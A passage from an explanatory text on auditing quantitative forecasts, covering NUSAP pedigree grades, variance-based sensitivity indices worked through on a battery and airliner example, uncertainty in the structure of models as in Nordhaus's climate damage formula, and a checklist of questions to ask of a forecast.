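Funtowicz and Ravetz's 1990 book on uncertainty proposed a notation called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the battery forecast, the numeral is 30, the unit is years from now and the spread is a factor of about three either way. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, such as "probably optimistic". The pedigree records how the forecaster got the number, in this case by multiplying three guesses.

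Assessors usually grade pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, such as the quality of the method and whether anyone has checked the result independently. For empirical basis, a common scale gives 4 for a large sample of direct measurements, 3 for a small sample, 2 for figures derived from other data, 1 for an educated guess and 0 for crude speculation. A low grade matters most when the number also strongly influences the result, so it helps to list each number's grade next to its influence. The grades below are illustrative.

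| Number | Origin | Empirical grade | Influence on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's starting time horizon | METR's tests | 3 | Small |
| Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress | Mainly one paper on image classifiers, adjusted by judgement | 2 | Large |
| AI 2027's 10% shortening of each doubling | Forecasters' judgement | 1 | Large |
| Drake's fraction of habitable planets where life begins | One planet | 0 | Large |

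Experts can disagree about a grade, and adding up grades on different criteria would create another falsely precise number. The table is useful mainly for deciding where to look first.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

Many modellers judge each input's influence by changing it while holding the others fixed. This can miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Suppose an electric airliner needs either a new battery chemistry or a much lighter airframe, and each has an even chance of failing. The table shows the wait for the airliner in years.

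| | Airframe works | Airframe fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemistry works** | 30 | 30 |
| **Chemistry fails** | 30 | 70 |

If a modeller starts with both projects working and lets only one fail, the forecast stays at 30 years, whether the failure is in the chemistry or the airframe. Neither input seems to matter, although one forecast in four is 70 years because both projects fail.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies everything together and then works out how much of the spread comes from each input. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The mean here is 40 years, so the variance is (10² + 10² + 10² + 30²) / 4 = 300. For an output *Y* and an input *X*, the first-order index is

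S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average output once *X* is known. If the chemistry works, the average wait is 30 years, and if it fails, the average is 50. The variance of those two averages is 100, so S is 100/300, or one third. The index for the airframe is also one third. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

A second measure, the total index, includes an input's interactions with other inputs. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if people knew every other input. The chemistry makes no difference if the airframe works, so the remaining variance is 0. If the airframe fails, the wait is either 30 or 70 years, with a variance of 400. The average of 0 and 400 is 200, which is two thirds of the total variance of 300, so the total index for the chemistry is two thirds. It is safe to ignore an input only if its total index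 is close to zero.

The same calculation works for four of the AI 2027 dates given earlier. With constant doubling times, it takes 45 months to reach the lower capability threshold and 73 to reach the higher one. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it takes 29 and 37. When all four cases have equal weight, the shape of the curve accounts for 61% of the variance, about twice the threshold's 29%, and their interaction accounts for the rest.

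Changing one input at a time covers even less of the range of possibilities when there are more inputs. If each input has a minimum and a maximum, all the combinations form a box, and one-at-a-time changes from the centre never leave the largest ball that fits inside it. That ball fills 52% of the box with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten.

The indices depend on the ranges that the modeller enters. An input whose range is too narrow looks unimportant, and a point estimate always scores zero. The indices would therefore have been zero for the 10% shortening in the original AI 2027 model and for Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress. So auditors should check the pedigree of the fixed numbers before trusting the indices.

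### Mistakes that no range can reveal

All these calculations assume that the equation is right. Pindyck gives the example of the damage formula in Nordhaus's climate model, which uses the square of the temperature increase. Someone who expected damage to rise faster might use the cube. The table compares simple versions of the two formulas, each set to give a 3% loss of GDP at 3°C of warming.

| Warming | Loss using the square | Loss using the cube |
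|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 3°C | 3% | 3% |
| 4°C | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| 6°C | 11% | 20% |

Up to 3°C, the two formulas give such similar losses that one could hardly tell them apart using noisy data, but at 6°C one gives almost twice the loss of the other. Changing the parameter in the first formula does not turn it into the second. If the first is adjusted to give a 20% loss at 6°C, it also gives a loss of about 6% at 3°C.

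Pindyck concludes that modellers who don't know the equations should do a simple sensitivity analysis on the key parameters, which he considers more transparent than a Monte Carlo simulation (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Robert Pindyck on climate change models*, 2018). Saltelli and colleagues would also vary the equations. Modellers can do this by treating the choice of equation as another input, as in the AI 2027 calculation above. A simple analysis is easier to follow, but it can miss interactions between inputs.

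Neither can include an equation that nobody has thought of, such as one for water running through the cracks at Yucca Mountain. Finding such an omission takes new measurements, a failed prediction, or a critic who knows something the modellers do not.

### Questions to ask of a forecast

A reader without the time or skill to rerun a model can still ask the following questions, and can learn something if the authors have no answer.

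| Question | Tool |
|---|---|
| Would the authors have reached a different conclusion if the model had given a different result? | Counterfactual test |
| Are the parts easier to estimate than the whole, and could the errors all go the same way? | Decomposition research |
| What did the authors assume without saying so, and does the model answer the question people are asking? | Sensitivity auditing |
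| Where did the most influential numbers come from? | NUSAP pedigree |
| Which inputs account for most of the spread when everything varies at once, and which had no range? | Variance-based sensitivity analysis |
| What would another equation that fits the same data predict? | Comparison of model structures |
| Which values would change my decision, and are they within the honest range? | Inverting the model |
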